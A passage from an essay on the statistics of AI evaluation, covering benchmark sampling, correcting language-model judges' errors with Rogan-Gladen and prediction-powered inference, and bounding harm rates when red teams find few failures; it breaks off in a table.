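They also found that the variants contain larger numbers than the originals, which makes the arithmetic harder regardless of how well a model reasons. Five of the eight models no longer showed a significant effect under any of four other prompt formats. The size of the numbers accounted for half of the remaining significant results.

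This undermines the claim that language models in general cannot reason, but it doesn't show that the other 12 models were unaffected. With 100 templates, a real drop of a few points could easily fail to reach statistical significance. The agreement among the 25 models isn't conclusive either, because they all answered the same 100 original questions. If those happened to be easier than their variants, every model would do worse on the variants.

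### The case for drawing items at random

Kawano and colleagues argue that evaluators should build probability samples wherever they can. This is easy with a published benchmark, because the benchmark is itself a list of items to sample from. Evaluators who want to save money often use a statistical model trained on other systems' results to choose a subset that looks representative. Kawano and colleagues cite a comparison in which none of these methods consistently beat a random subset when the new system was more accurate than the older ones.

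Random sampling can give some questions a higher chance of selection than others. Wu, Nair and Candès (2026), in *Efficient Evaluation of LLM Performance with Statistical Guarantees*, treat a benchmark as a finite population and are more likely to pick the questions that seem most informative given earlier models' results. On two collections of benchmarks, their method gave intervals as narrow as uniform sampling did, with as few as a fifth of the questions. The intervals are designed to keep their stated coverage in large samples, which cannot be guaranteed for a subset chosen by judgement.

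The argument is stronger for deployed systems, because a company's logs are a list of real uses. But the conversations that reach a human grader are often those that a customer complained about or a reviewer happened to notice. Kawano and colleagues simulated this with PRISM, a dataset in which people rated every response they received from language models. They drew samples in which responses that the user had rejected were about twice as likely to appear as the others, and analysed them as if they were random samples. The bias persisted as the samples grew, and the coverage of the 95% intervals fell well below 95%.

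When the sample was 5% of the population, the correlation between being in the sample and the rating was only 0.029 in absolute value. An identity from the statistician Xiao-Li Meng gives the error of a sample average as this correlation times √((1 − *f*)/*f*) times the standard deviation of the outcomes, where *f* is the share of the population in the sample. For *f* = 0.05, the error is 0.13 standard deviations. A random sample of about 60 responses would typically be as accurate as the 5% sample, even if the 5% sample contains many thousands of responses.

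### The limits of an imagined population

For most benchmarks, evaluators cannot sample randomly from the intended population and have to imagine one instead, such as Miller's question universe. The main objection is that this universe by definition contains whatever questions the same makers would have written, so a confidence interval for it gives no information about performance in real use.

Several recent papers caution against extending their results to real-world use. *ASSERT* (2026), which describes a system for auditing AI models with generated test conversations, reports Wilson intervals but warns that they do not extend to deployment traffic or any other population outside the audit's design. In *Agent Evaluation Reliability*, Hardy, Azam and colleagues (2026) generalise to new tasks that resemble those in the AI agent benchmarks they analyse, but say that this does not establish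 that a benchmark represents real-world uses.

*Aggregate Disambiguation Systems* (2026) recommends specifying a distribution of the workload instead of treating a list of benchmark problems as a population. One simple way is to state how common each kind of task will be. Suppose a benchmark is half programming and half writing. Model A scores 80% on programming and 60% on writing, and Model B scores 70% and 72%, so B leads by 71% to 70%. For a company whose work is 80% programming and 20% writing, the weighted scores are 76% for A and about 70% for B. Adding more items of the same two kinds would only confirm B's lead on the benchmark. The weighting helps the company only if the benchmark's programming and writing tasks resemble its own, and the company can't determine that from the benchmark alone.

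The objection is correct, but the imagined population is still useful. A lead that might vanish with another set of similar questions is poor evidence of a lead in real use, where the questions will differ more. The interval for items like these is best read as the minimum uncertainty about deployment, and a lead too small to exceed that uncertainty is weak evidence that a model is better. Miller's formulas do not establish that the interval covers the full uncertainty.

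### How to test the assumption

A benchmark's makers could partly test whether its items behave like a random sample of similar items. They could write a second set by the same procedure, keep it private, and give both sets to the same models. If the usual confidence intervals are right, a model's two scores should differ by more than 1.96 standard errors of the difference about 5% of the time. Since all the models would be tested on the same two sets of items, the test would need several benchmarks, not just many models on one.

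A single benchmark can still reveal a large discrepancy. With 400 old and 400 new items and a model that scores about 70%, the standard error of the difference is 3.2 points, so the comparison has an 80% chance of detecting a true drop of 9 points. A drop that appears only in models trained after the benchmark's publication would suggest that their training data included the questions. If older models' scores also drop, the new items are probably harder, as they were in GSM-Symbolic, where the numbers were larger.

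A random sample of real tasks would be the decisive evidence about real use. An evaluator could draw a few hundred from a company's logs, run both models on them, grade the results without knowing which model produced which, and compare the gap with the one on the benchmark. Agreement in one company would be weak evidence about others, but agreement across many workplaces would be good reason to trust the benchmark as a substitute. If the gaps often had opposite signs, the benchmark's intervals would be irrelevant to anyone choosing a model.

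## When the evaluator makes mistakes

Most of the intervals so far treat every grade as correct. But a language model acting as a judge gets some grades wrong. Evaluators therefore need to know which judge makes fewer mistakes, and how the chosen judge's mistakes distort comparisons between systems.

### Judges on the same 400 pairs

*Judging the Judges* compares ways of prompting five language models as judges. In the first test, MT-Bench, the judge sees two chatbot answers and must pick the better one or declare a tie. Its verdict is correct if it matches the one people gave. With the plain prompt, the judge gives a verdict with reasons. With the combined prompt, it also reasons step by step and gives scores on five criteria. It receives the combined prompt twice, with the answers in opposite orders, and the result is a tie if the verdicts differ. The second test, LLMBar, contains pairs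 in which one answer is clearly better and the other has only superficial appeal.

| Judge | MT-Bench, plain | MT-Bench, combined | LLMBar, plain | LLMBar, combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 66.0% | 65.5% | 83.5% | 76.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 58.0% | 69.5% | 74.0% | 78.0% |
| GPT-4o | 65.0% | 65.7% | 73.4% | 65.3% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 65.0% | 69.5% | 66.5% | 53.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 63.5% | 71.0% | 80.0% | 81.0% |

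With 400 MT-Bench pairs, the smallest gain the study could reliably detect was about 4 to 5 points. The gains for Claude (11.5 points) and Flash (7.5 points) are well above that. The paper rightly doesn't present the small changes for Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-4o as evidence of no effect.

According to the power formula for paired scores, a threshold of 4 to 5 points implies that exactly one of the two judges is right on 8% to 13% of the pairs. That is plausible for two prompts given to the same model, but different models probably disagree more often. If the share were 25%, the smallest detectable gap would be 7 points. The paper's headline finding is that a mid-tier judge, Flash, can outperform more expensive ones. But with the same prompt, Flash leads Claude by 1.5 points, or six pairs, which is far too small a gap to show that Flash is more accurate. The better argument for Flash is that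 it costs about a fifteenth as much.

The ranking also depends on the items. The combined prompt raised Llama's accuracy by 4.5 points on MT-Bench and lowered it by 13 on LLMBar. A likely reason is that one answer in each LLMBar pair is always better, so every tie the judge declares is a mistake. Evaluators should compare judges on the kind of output the judges will grade.

### Agreement beyond chance

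Raw agreement with the reference labels, or accuracy, can make a useless judge look good when one label is much more common than the other. Suppose 10 of 100 responses are harmful. Judge C labels every response harmless and agrees with 90% of the reference labels. Judge D flags 9 of the 10 harmful responses but also 12 of the 90 harmless ones, so it agrees with only 87%.

Cohen's kappa compares the observed agreement *p*_o with *p*_e, the agreement expected if the judge had handed out its verdicts at random in the same proportions:

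κ = (*p*_o − *p*_e) / (1 − *p*_e).

Judge C never flags anything, so its expected agreement is 0.10 × 0 + 0.90 × 1 = 0.90 and its kappa is 0. Judge D flags 21% of responses. Its expected agreement is 0.10 × 0.21 + 0.90 × 0.79 = 0.732, and its kappa is (0.87 − 0.732)/0.268, or 0.51. C has the higher accuracy, but D has the higher kappa and is the better choice for finding harmful responses.

Kappa has its own weakness, because it depends on the mix of labels. *PersonalAI 2.0* (Menschikov, Iskornev and colleagues, 2026) used a small language model to grade question-answering systems and compared its verdicts with the majority vote of three people. On answers from one system, HippoRAG 2, the judge agreed with the people 92% of the time on one benchmark and 91% on another, but kappa was 0.73 on the first and 0.82 on the second. The people had marked 84% of the answers correct on the first benchmark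 and 53% on the second, so the agreement expected by chance was about 70% and 50%. Kappa was lower on the first benchmark mostly because its questions were easier.

Youden's index, *J* = sensitivity + specificity − 1, avoids this problem. Sensitivity is the share of truly positive outputs that the judge labels correctly, and specificity is the same share for truly negative outputs. *J* doesn't change with the mix of positive and negative outputs as long as both shares stay the same. It is 0 for Judge C and 0.90 + 0.87 − 1 = 0.77 for Judge D. However, *J* doesn't show which mistakes a judge makes or how uncertain the figures are. Judge D's sensitivity is estimated from only ten harmful responses, and its Wilson interval runs from 60% to 98%.

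### A non-significant result is not equivalence

Menschikov and colleagues also tested whether their judge gave the same scores as the people. They used 100 answers from each of three systems on each of five benchmarks, which made 15 comparisons. Using McNemar's exact test, they found a significant difference in only one, and they concluded that the other 14 validated the judge as a reliable proxy for human evaluation.

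In ten of the 15 comparisons, the exact test could not have reached significance, even if every disagreement had pointed the same way, because the judge and the people disagreed on five answers or fewer.

The judge's score was lower than the people's in 14 of the 15 comparisons. Across all 1,500 answers, the judge accepted 15 that the people had rejected and rejected 54 that they had accepted, a gap of 2.6 points. If the answers were independent, *z* would be (54 − 15)/√69 = 4.7. The three systems answered the same questions, so the answers come in clusters of three, but even perfect correlation within clusters would only reduce *z* to 2.7. Menschikov and colleagues mention a "slight conservative bias" of two to three points, which seems inconsistent with their conclusion that there was no significant systematic bias.

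An equivalence test reverses the burden of proof. The evaluator first chooses a margin δ, the largest gap that wouldn't matter in practice. The null hypothesis is that the true gap is at least that large, and the evaluator has to reject it in both directions. With an observed gap *d*,

*z*₁ = (*d* + δ)/SE and *z*₂ = (δ − *d*)/SE

must both exceed 1.645. This is the same as requiring the 90% interval to lie entirely between −δ and +δ. The interval is 90% rather than 95% because each of the two tests has a 5% error rate, and the true gap can't lie beyond both ends at once.

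On HippoRAG 2's answers to Natural Questions, a set of real search queries, the judge accepted two answers that the people rejected and rejected six that the people accepted. The gap is −4 points, with a standard error of 2.8. For a margin of 5 points, *z*₂ is 3.2 but *z*₁ is only 0.36, so the result doesn't establish equivalence. The 90% interval runs from −8.6 to +0.6.

Only four of the 15 comparisons would pass with a 5-point margin, and none would with the Bonett–Price interval, which works better when there are so few disagreements. The pooled data would pass even if each question's three answers were perfectly correlated, because the 90% interval would then run from about 1 to 4 points. On average across these tests, then, the judge is stricter than the people, but the difference is small enough for the two to count as equivalent within 5 points.

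Planning an equivalence study requires a different sample size. If the true gap is zero, an 80% chance of passing requires

*n* = (1.645 + 1.28)² × *p*_disc / δ²

items, where *p*_disc is the share of discordant items. When 5% of items are discordant, a 5-point margin needs about 170 items and a 2-point margin about 1,070.

### Correcting a score for the judge's errors

Now suppose the evaluator has chosen a judge and uses it to measure a system's accuracy. Let θ be the true share of correct outputs, *q*₁ the judge's sensitivity and *q*₀ its specificity. The judge accepts a share *q*₁ of the correct outputs and wrongly accepts a share 1 − *q*₀ of the incorrect ones. The share it accepts is therefore expected to be

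*p* = θ*q*₁ + (1 − θ)(1 − *q*₀).

Solving for θ gives the Rogan-Gladen correction, which epidemiologists have used since 1978 to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect test:

θ = (*p* + *q*₀ − 1) / (*q*₀ + *q*₁ − 1).

The denominator is Youden's *J*. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) applies the correction to language-model judges. It estimates *q*₁ and *q*₀ from a calibration set of outputs that people have also labelled, with *m*₁ correct outputs and *m*₀ incorrect ones.

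Suppose the judge accepts 70% of 1,000 outputs. On a calibration set of 50 correct and 50 incorrect outputs, it accepts 45 of the correct ones and rejects 40 of the incorrect ones, so its sensitivity is 0.90 and its specificity is 0.80. The corrected accuracy is (0.70 + 0.80 − 1)/(0.90 + 0.80 − 1), or 71.4%.

The correction barely changes the score here because the two kinds of mistake almost cancel. For this judge, they cancel exactly when the true accuracy is 0.2/0.3, or 66.7%. The raw score is too high below that point and too low above it. A system with a true accuracy of 30% would get a raw score of 41%, and one with a true accuracy of 95% would get 86.5%.

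The uncertainty changes far more than the score. Lee and colleagues derive the standard error with the delta method. A small change in *p* changes the corrected accuracy by 1/*J* times as much, a change in *q*₁ by −θ/*J* times, and a change in *q*₀ by (1 − θ)/*J* times. Squaring these slopes, multiplying each by the variance of the matching proportion and adding the results gives

SE = (1/*J*) √( *p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + (1 − θ)² *q*₀(1 − *q*₀)/*m*₀ + θ² *q*₁(1 − *q*₁)/*m*₁ ).

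In the example, the three terms under the square root are 0.00021, 0.00026 and 0.00092. The standard error is 5.3 points, so the 95% margin is 10.4 points, compared with 2.8 for the uncorrected score. Judging more outputs would hardly help, because even an unlimited number would leave a margin of 9.6 points. With 100 calibration outputs of each kind, the margin would be 7.9 points.

For small calibration sets, Lee and colleagues recommend an adjusted interval. The adjustment adds one success and one failure to each calibration count and about two of each to the judge's verdicts, then shifts the centre slightly. Here the adjusted interval runs from 62% to 84%, while the plain interval runs from 61% to 82%.

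They also suggest dividing the calibration labels unevenly. In this example, the best split of 100 labels is about 65 correct outputs and 35 incorrect ones, though it reduces the margin only from 10.4 to 10.1 points. Choosing outputs by the judge's verdict to fill these quotas would distort both error rates.

A corrected interval can be wide because it includes uncertainty that the raw interval leaves out. But the correction can also move an estimate further from the truth. In this example, the raw score would typically miss the true accuracy by about 2 points and the corrected one by about 5. However, the evaluator can't assume the raw score is close without calibration labels to show it. The corrected value can also be impossible. If the same judge accepted only 15% of outputs, the formula would give −7%, a sign of sampling error or of a calibration set that doesn't fit the task.

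### When the judge treats systems differently

If the judge has the same sensitivity and specificity on both systems, the raw gap is the true gap multiplied by *J*:

*p*_A − *p*_B = *J* × (θ_A − θ_B).

A true lead of 10 points looks like 7 when *J* is 0.7. The judge's mistakes make the difference harder to detect, but they can't reverse it unless the judge is worse than chance. An evaluator who only wants to know which system is better can therefore compare the raw scores, provided the error rates are equal for both systems.

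Suppose instead that two systems are both right on 70% of outputs and the judge's sensitivity is 0.9 for both, but its specificity is 0.9 on System A and 0.7 on System B. System B's wrong answers may simply sound more convincing. The raw scores are

System A: 0.70 × 0.9 + 0.30 × 0.1 = 66%

System B: 0.70 × 0.9 + 0.30 × 0.3 = 72%.

Although the two systems are equally good, the 95% interval for System B's lead runs from 2 to 10 points with 1,000 outputs from each system, and from about 4.7 to 7.3 points with 10,000.

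A judge can have the same overall accuracy on two systems and still cause this problem. Chouldechova and colleagues describe two systems with a true attack success rate of 0.5 and a judge that is right 80% of the time on each, but the expected observed rates are 0.46 and 0.60. The judge therefore detects 76% of successful attacks on the first system and 90% on the second, and wrongly counts 16% and 30% of failed attacks as successes.

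Such differences occur in practice. Chouldechova and colleagues cite a study in which two judges often mistook a distinctive safe behaviour of Claude 2.1 for harm, but rarely made this mistake with other models. Jailbreaks can have the same effect, because adding nonsense text to a prompt may make a model produce garbled replies, which some judges count as successful attacks. In *Judging the Judges*, two people compared 30 pairs of answers with matching content and preferred the version with headings and lists in 57% of them, while four of the five judges preferred it in 73% to 97%. A judge like that would favour whichever system formats its answers more heavily.

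### One calibration set or two

Reusing one calibration set for every system saves labels, but *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) shows that it can badly distort comparisons. With shared error rates, the Rogan-Gladen correction divides the raw gap by *J*, so it can't change the gap's sign and it enlarges any bias. In the example above, using the average rates of 0.9 and 0.8 for both systems would increase System B's false lead from 6 points to 8.6. Calibrating each system separately would give 70% for both.

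Fiedler simulated two systems whose accuracies differed by 5 points. In one series, *J* was 0.3 on the first system and up to 0.6 on the second. When *J* on the second system was 0.6, the shared correction had more bias and lower coverage than the raw scores. Separate corrections avoided much of the bias but were often too imprecise to be useful.

He then compared two small models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B, on mathematics and biology questions from MMLU-Pro, a harder successor to MMLU:

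| Subject | Judge | *J* on Gemma's answers | *J* on Qwen's answers | Difference (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | Mistral Large | 0.397 | 0.516 | −0.119 (−0.253 to 0.016) |
| Mathematics | Gemma 4 31B | 0.642 | 0.671 | −0.030 (−0.140 to 0.082) |
| Biology | Mistral Large | 0.094 | 0.382 | −0.289 (−0.456 to −0.125) |
| Biology | Gemma 4 31B | 0.181 | 0.528 | −0.347 (−0.505 to −0.190) |

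On Gemma's biology answers, Mistral Large was barely better than guessing, and the interval for its *J* included zero. Fiedler reports a case in the study where the shared correction produced a confident but wrong ranking of the models. Even in mathematics, where the judges did better, Mistral Large's raw verdicts put the wrong model ahead by 4.6 points when the true gap was 0.3 points.

Fiedler proposes reporting *J* for each system and the difference between them, with intervals. He cautions that an interval containing zero is necessary but not sufficient to justify sharing. In the first row of the table, for example, the difference is not significant but could be as large as 0.25.

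The check can also miss a problem, because sensitivity and specificity can change in opposite directions and leave *J* the same. In Chouldechova's example, *J* is 0.6 on both systems, yet the shared correction would turn a false gap of 14 points into one of 23. This can't happen in Fiedler's simulations, which keep sensitivity and specificity equal to each other. Evaluators should compare each error rate separately across systems.

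Checking whether error rates are equal requires labels for every system, so the first evaluation saves much less labeling than promised. Fiedler suggests that evaluators who have shown that error rates are stable for a particular judge and set of models can share calibration in later evaluations. That seems reasonable until a developer updates the judge or one of the models.

### Prediction-powered inference

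Prediction-powered inference takes the judge's average verdict on many outputs and adds its average error on a small labelled sample. If ŷ is the judge's verdict (1 or 0) and *y* the human label,

θ̂ = (1/*N*) Σ ŷ*ᵢ* + (1/*n*) Σ (*yⱼ* − ŷ*ⱼ*).

The first sum covers the *N* outputs that the judge graded, and the second covers the *n* outputs that people also labelled. Suppose the judge accepts 70% of 1,000 outputs. People label another 100 random outputs from the same system and find 71 correct. The judge accepts 70 of the 100, because it wrongly rejects seven and wrongly accepts six. The average error is +1 point, so the estimate rises from 70% to 71%.

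The method first appeared under this name in the machine-learning literature in 2023. *PPI is the Difference Estimator* (Mozer, 2026) points out that survey statisticians have had the same formula since 1976. A survey might have a rough prediction for every household but accurate interviews with only a few. The difference estimator uses the interviews to correct the average prediction. According to *Fixed-Size Active Statistical Inference* (Skalnes and Oberst, 2026), the idea also arose independently in causal inference.

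The estimate is unbiased however bad the judge is, provided the labelled outputs are a random sample of the outputs of interest. A bad judge only makes it less precise. When the two sets of outputs are independent, its variance is

Var(*y* − ŷ)/*n* + Var(ŷ)/*N*.

When the judge is accurate, the errors vary less than the labels themselves, and the estimate is more precise than the labels alone. If it is not, the judge can make things worse. A refinement called PPI++ therefore gives the judge a weight λ:

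θ̂ = *ȳ*_labelled + λ × ( average ŷ over all *N* − average ŷ over the labelled *n* ).

With λ = 1 this is the original method, and with λ = 0 it ignores the judge. The analyst chooses the λ that minimises the variance, which Mozer identifies with the coefficient in another survey method, the generalized regression estimator. For the 1,000 judged and 100 labelled outputs above, the best weight is about 0.62. All four available methods estimate 71%, but their margins differ:

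| Method | 95% margin |
|---|---|
| Human labels alone | ±8.9 points |
| Rogan-Gladen | ±10.2 points |
| Prediction-powered, λ = 1 | ±7.6 points |
| PPI++, λ = 0.62 | ±6.7 points |

In this example, adding the thousand judged outputs with the Rogan-Gladen correction gives a less precise result than using the 100 human labels alone. PPI++ is as precise as about 175 human labels. If the system's true accuracy were 95%, the same judge would be wrong about twice as often as the system. The margin would then be 4.3 points with human labels alone, 6.5 with the original prediction-powered method and 3.9 with PPI++. Fiedler cites a comparison by Chen and colleagues that also found PPI++ more efficient than Rogan-Gladen, especially with poor judges.

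The Rogan-Gladen correction works better than prediction-powered inference when the calibration set has a different share of correct outputs from the test. Suppose the true accuracy is 70% and the judge, with sensitivity 0.9 and specificity 0.8, accepts 69%. In the evaluator's old calibration set, half the outputs are correct and the judge accepts 55%, so prediction-powered inference subtracts 5 points and estimates 64%. Rogan-Gladen uses only the judge's error rates among correct and among incorrect outputs, and gives 70%. Lee and colleagues prefer it for this reason, but it works only if those error rates are the same for the old and new outputs, an assumption that failed in Fiedler's biology test.

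An evaluator who can label a random sample of each system's outputs doesn't need that assumption and should use PPI++. The samples have to be separate because a pooled correction adds the same amount to both systems' scores, which leaves the gap between them unchanged. In the example of Systems A and B, the judge's average error is +4 points on A and −2 on B, so a pooled correction would add 1 point to each and the false 6-point lead would remain. Mozer notes that more labels don't reduce this bias.

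Evaluators can also choose which outputs to label, for example by favouring those where the judge seems unsure, as long as they weight each labelled output by the inverse of its selection probability. Recent methods usually make an independent random choice for each output, so the number of labels varies. With 10,000 outputs and an average selection probability of about 2%, the evaluator would expect to label 200 outputs but might have to label 170 or 230. Skalnes and Oberst fix the number in advance with conditional Poisson sampling, which in effect repeats the random draw until it selects exactly 200. They prove that in large samples the estimate is never less precise than with independent choices. But if the predictions that guide the selection are very bad, simple random sampling can be more precise than either method.

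### When the reference labels are wrong

All these methods assume the human labels are correct. Lee and colleagues state this assumption and leave disagreement between people to future work. Even high agreement doesn't show that the labels are correct. The three people in Menschikov and colleagues' study agreed almost perfectly, but they all worked from the same reference answers, so an error in one of those answers could have misled all three.

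If two judges' errors are independent of errors in the labels, wrong labels only make the better judge's lead look smaller. When a share *e* of binary labels is wrong, the measured gap is 1 − 2*e* times the true gap. With 10% of labels wrong, a measured lead of 12 points, like Judge A's, would correspond to a true lead of 15 points.

A judge that shares the annotators' mistakes can score higher than a more accurate judge. Suppose 10 of 100 labels are wrong. A perfect judge scores 90%. A second judge is right on 87 of the 90 correctly labelled outputs and repeats the annotators' mistake on eight of the other ten, so it scores 95%, although its true accuracy is 89%. This could happen if both the annotators and the second judge favour confident or neatly formatted answers.

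If annotators mislabel some of the random sample, Rogan-Gladen and prediction-powered inference both estimate the share of outputs the annotators would accept rather than the true accuracy. If a system's true accuracy is 71.4% and annotators mislabel 5% of correct outputs and 5% of incorrect ones, they would accept 69.3%, and neither method's confidence interval would account for the two-point difference. For contested concepts such as "harmful", the annotators' verdict may be the only workable definition of the truth. The share they would accept is then the right quantity to estimate, although another group of annotators could define the concept differently.

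For questions with a definite answer, an evaluator can have experts recheck a random sample of labels without seeing the judge's verdict or the system's name. If the labels are wrong on a share *e* of each system's outputs, each estimate can be off by at most *e*, and the gap between two systems by at most 2*e*. An error rate of 2% could create or hide a gap of 4 percentage points, but only if every mistake raised one system's score or lowered the other's.

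## What a red team that finds few or no failures can show

Finding no failures only limits how high a system's failure rate can plausibly be. Suppose a red team sends a system the 520 prompts in AdvBench and gets no harmful responses. A system that fails on one prompt in a thousand would pass the same test 59% of the time.

### The rule of three

If the true failure rate is *p* and the prompts are independent, the chance of passing one prompt is 1 − *p* and the chance of passing all *n* is (1 − *p*)^*n*. The 95% upper bound is the rate at which a clean result would have only a 5% chance:

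(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05, so *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*).

For 520 prompts this is 0.57%, or about one in 174. Taking logarithms gives a shortcut. The natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3, and for small rates the logarithm of 1 − *p* is almost exactly −*p*, so *np* ≈ 3 and

*p* ≈ 3/*n*.

James Hanley and Abby Lippman-Hand published this "rule of three" in a medical journal in 1983. It is accurate enough for most purposes above about 30 trials. Even with 20 trials, it gives 15%, close to the exact 14%.

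The bound is one-sided and puts all of the 5% error on the upper side, because a rate can't be lower than zero. A two-sided 95% Clopper-Pearson interval puts only 2.5% there, which raises the upper limit to 0.71%, so a report should specify which bound it gives.

Surgeons needed the rule because many were publishing series of operations with no deaths. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) applied it to well-known reports on keyhole surgery, none of which recorded a major blood vessel injury that led to death or the loss of a limb. Depending on the report, the true risk could have been as high as 4 in 1,000 or 12 in 100. The second figure is larger because those surgeons had reported fewer operations, and it isn't evidence that they were more dangerous.

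The same reasoning works when the red team finds a few failures. The analyst looks for the rate at which that many failures or fewer would have a 5% chance:

| Failures found | Approximate upper bound | With 520 prompts |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0/*n* | 0.57% |
| 1 | 4.7/*n* | 0.91% |
| 2 | 6.3/*n* | 1.21% |
| 4 | 9.2/*n* | 1.75% |

### Using the bound in later calculations

Adding the upper bounds on several failure rates can give a bound on their sum that is far too high. Suppose a system passes all 300 prompts in each of ten categories of harm. The 95% upper bound on the failure rate is about 1% for each category, and adding the ten gives 10%. But if the ten rates added up to 10%, the chance of no failures in all 3,000 trials would be practically zero. The correct 95% bound on their sum is about 1%.

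Another mistake is to compare an upper bound for one system with an observed failure rate for another. Suppose a new system passes 100 prompts and an old one fails on 5 of 1,000. The rule of three gives an upper bound of 3% for the new system, while the old system's observed rate is 0.5%. An analyst who compared these figures would call the new system six times as risky, although it had no failures in the test. *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* warns against both mistakes.

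A Bayesian analysis gives a full distribution for the failure rate instead of a single limit, but when a red team finds no failures, the result depends heavily on the prior. For 520 prompts with no failures, the 95% upper limit is 0.57% with a uniform prior and about 0.37% with a Jeffreys prior. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* points out that such supposedly neutral priors can give conflicting advice, and recommends "candid" priors based on what is already known. Candid priors suit a company's internal decisions, but a sceptical reader of a published safety claim may prefer a bound that doesn't depend on the company's prior.

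### How far a clean result should shift belief

Kaur uses the same formula to work out, before any testing, which safety claims a clean result could support. The work is a July 2026 preprint by a single author at a security company, and Kaur says it contains no new mathematics.

Kaur defines the probability of false certification as the chance that a system with a given harm rate passes without a failure. Keeping it below 5% takes 299 prompts if the harm rate is 1%, because 0.99^299 is just under 0.05, and 2,995 prompts if the harm rate is 0.1%. The rule of three, solved for the number of prompts, gives about the same answers, since it divides 3 by the harm rate.

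A false-certification probability of 5% doesn't mean that a system with a clean result has a 5% chance of being unsafe. That chance also depends on how plausible an unsafe system was beforehand and how often a safe one would pass. Kaur therefore compares an unsafe harm rate *p*_u with an acceptable rate *p*_s. The likelihood ratio of a clean result is

Λ = [ (1 − *p*_u) / (1 − *p*_s) ]^*n*,

and multiplying the prior odds that the system is unsafe by Λ gives the new odds. If the two rates are 1% and 0.5%, a clean result on 520 prompts has a probability of 0.54% for the unsafe system and 7.4% for the acceptable one, so Λ is 0.073. Someone who thought the two equally likely should now give the unsafe rate a probability of about 7%. If the rates are 0.1% and 0.05%, Λ is 0.77 and the probability falls only from 50% to 44%.

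To reduce the odds to a chosen fraction τ of their previous value, the evaluator needs

*n* ≥ ln τ / ln[ (1 − *p*_u)/(1 − *p*_s) ]

clean prompts. Kaur's figures, for an acceptable rate that is half the unsafe one, are:

| What the clean result should achieve | Unsafe rate 1% | 0.1% | 0.01% | 0.001% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Halve the odds | 138 | 1,386 | 13,862 | 138,629 |
| False certification below 5% | 299 | 2,995 | 29,956 | 299,572 |
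| Cut the odds tenfold | 458 | 4,602 | 46,049 | 460,514 |
| Cut the odds a hundredfold | 915 | 9,204 | 92,097 | 921,028 |

The right row depends on the stakes. A regulator who considers an unsafe release a hundred times as bad as an unnecessary delay, and who starts from even odds that the system is unsafe, should ask for the hundredfold cut in those odds.

Comparing only two candidate rates can be misleading. In the first example above, a clean result would be surprising at either 1% or 0.5%, which suggests that the true rate is lower than both. Kaur also says that above a harm rate of about 0.13%, a clean result on 520 prompts is stronger evidence than a single failure. But the two results point in opposite directions over only part of that range, for unsafe rates between about 0.13% and 0.27%. At higher rates, a single failure also favours the acceptable system. At 1%, for example, the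 unsafe system should fail about five times and the acceptable one two or three times.

### Harms too rare for a benchmark

The required number of prompts grows in proportion to 1/*p*, so any limit on the size of a benchmark implies a harm rate below which a clean result is not informative enough. If *N* is the largest feasible number of prompts and *r* is the acceptable rate divided by the unsafe one, that rate is approximately

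*p*_min ≈ −ln τ / ( *N*(1 − *r*) ).

With *N* = 100,000, *r* = 0.5 and a target of halving the odds, the threshold rate is about one in 72,000. For a tenfold cut, it is one in 22,000. Below these rates, Kaur thinks developers should stop asking for larger benchmarks and rely on other kinds of evidence. Kaur doesn't claim that any particular catastrophic harm is this rare, since nobody has good estimates of the rates.

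Kaur calls the result an impossibility theorem, but the limit of 100,000 is an assumption about budgets. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) collected 10,000 responses to each of 313 harmful requests, or more than three million per model. That would be about thirty times Kaur's limit if the limit applied to responses, but they came from only 313 requests. Writing 100,000 truly different requests is much harder than generating text.

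### Bounding one system and comparing two

To show that a system's harm rate is below 1%, an evaluator needs 299 clean prompts. To detect that one system has a rate of 1% and another 0.5%, with 80% power in a one-sided test at the 5% level, the evaluator needs

*n* = (1.645 + 0.84)² × (0.01 × 0.99 + 0.005 × 0.995) / 0.005² ≈ 3,679

prompts for each system, or 4,670 in a two-sided test. In general, bounding a rare harm rate at *p* takes about 3/*p* prompts, and detecting a halving from *p* takes about 37/*p* per system.

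Comparing the two systems is harder because chance affects both results, and the gap between the failure rates is smaller than the amount either measured rate is likely to vary. With 299 prompts each, a system that fails 1% of the time would fail three times on average, and one that fails 0.5% of the time would fail one and a half times. The safer system would fail at least as often as the other in about a third of such comparisons. In Kaur's simulations, the power to detect this halving is 23% with AdvBench's 520 prompts and 19% with HarmBench's 400.

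If neither system fails, the evaluator can put an upper bound on both failure rates but can't rank the systems. If both are tested on the same number of independent prompts and one never fails, the other must fail at least six times for Fisher's two-sided test to give P < 0.05. A developer can therefore have good evidence that a new model's harm rate is below 1% but almost no evidence that the model is safer than its predecessor.

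### Four failures in 328 prompts

Counting in the wrong unit can make a system look safer than the results justify. In Anthropic's model card for Claude 2, four of 328 prompts produced a response more harmful than a fixed refusal, and Anthropic had sampled five responses to each prompt. Gizmodo's *Anthropic’s Claude 2 Is a Faster, Kinder, More Constricted Version* reported four harmful cases out of 328 without mentioning that each prompt had five responses.

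Dividing the four prompts by all 1,640 responses would be wrong because it counts failures in prompts and trials in responses. It would give a rate of 0.24%, with an interval of about 0.07% to 0.62%. If all five responses to each of the four prompts were harmful, the rate per response would be 1.2%, about twice the upper limit of that interval.

The responses to one prompt weren't independent either. Kaur notes that the model went wrong in about half of its responses to one of the four prompts. With five responses per prompt, a prompt like that produces at least one harmful response about 97% of the time, while a prompt with a 1% chance of harm per response produces one about 5% of the time. Once each has produced a failure, both prompts add one to a count of failed prompts, so the count doesn't show how much their failure rates differ.

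Anthropic announced that Claude 2 was "2x better" than Claude 1.3 at giving harmless responses to a large set of harmful prompts. The announcement may refer to a different set, but on 328 prompts, a drop from eight failures to four would not be significant. The unpaired test gives P ≈ 0.24. Even if Claude 2 failed only on prompts that Claude 1.3 had also failed, the exact McNemar test would give P = 0.125.

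Angell and colleagues show how far apart the units can be. They counted the requests that got a harmful reply when each model gave its single most probable answer, and then those with at least one harmful reply among 10,000 random ones:

| Model | Most probable answer | At least one of 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
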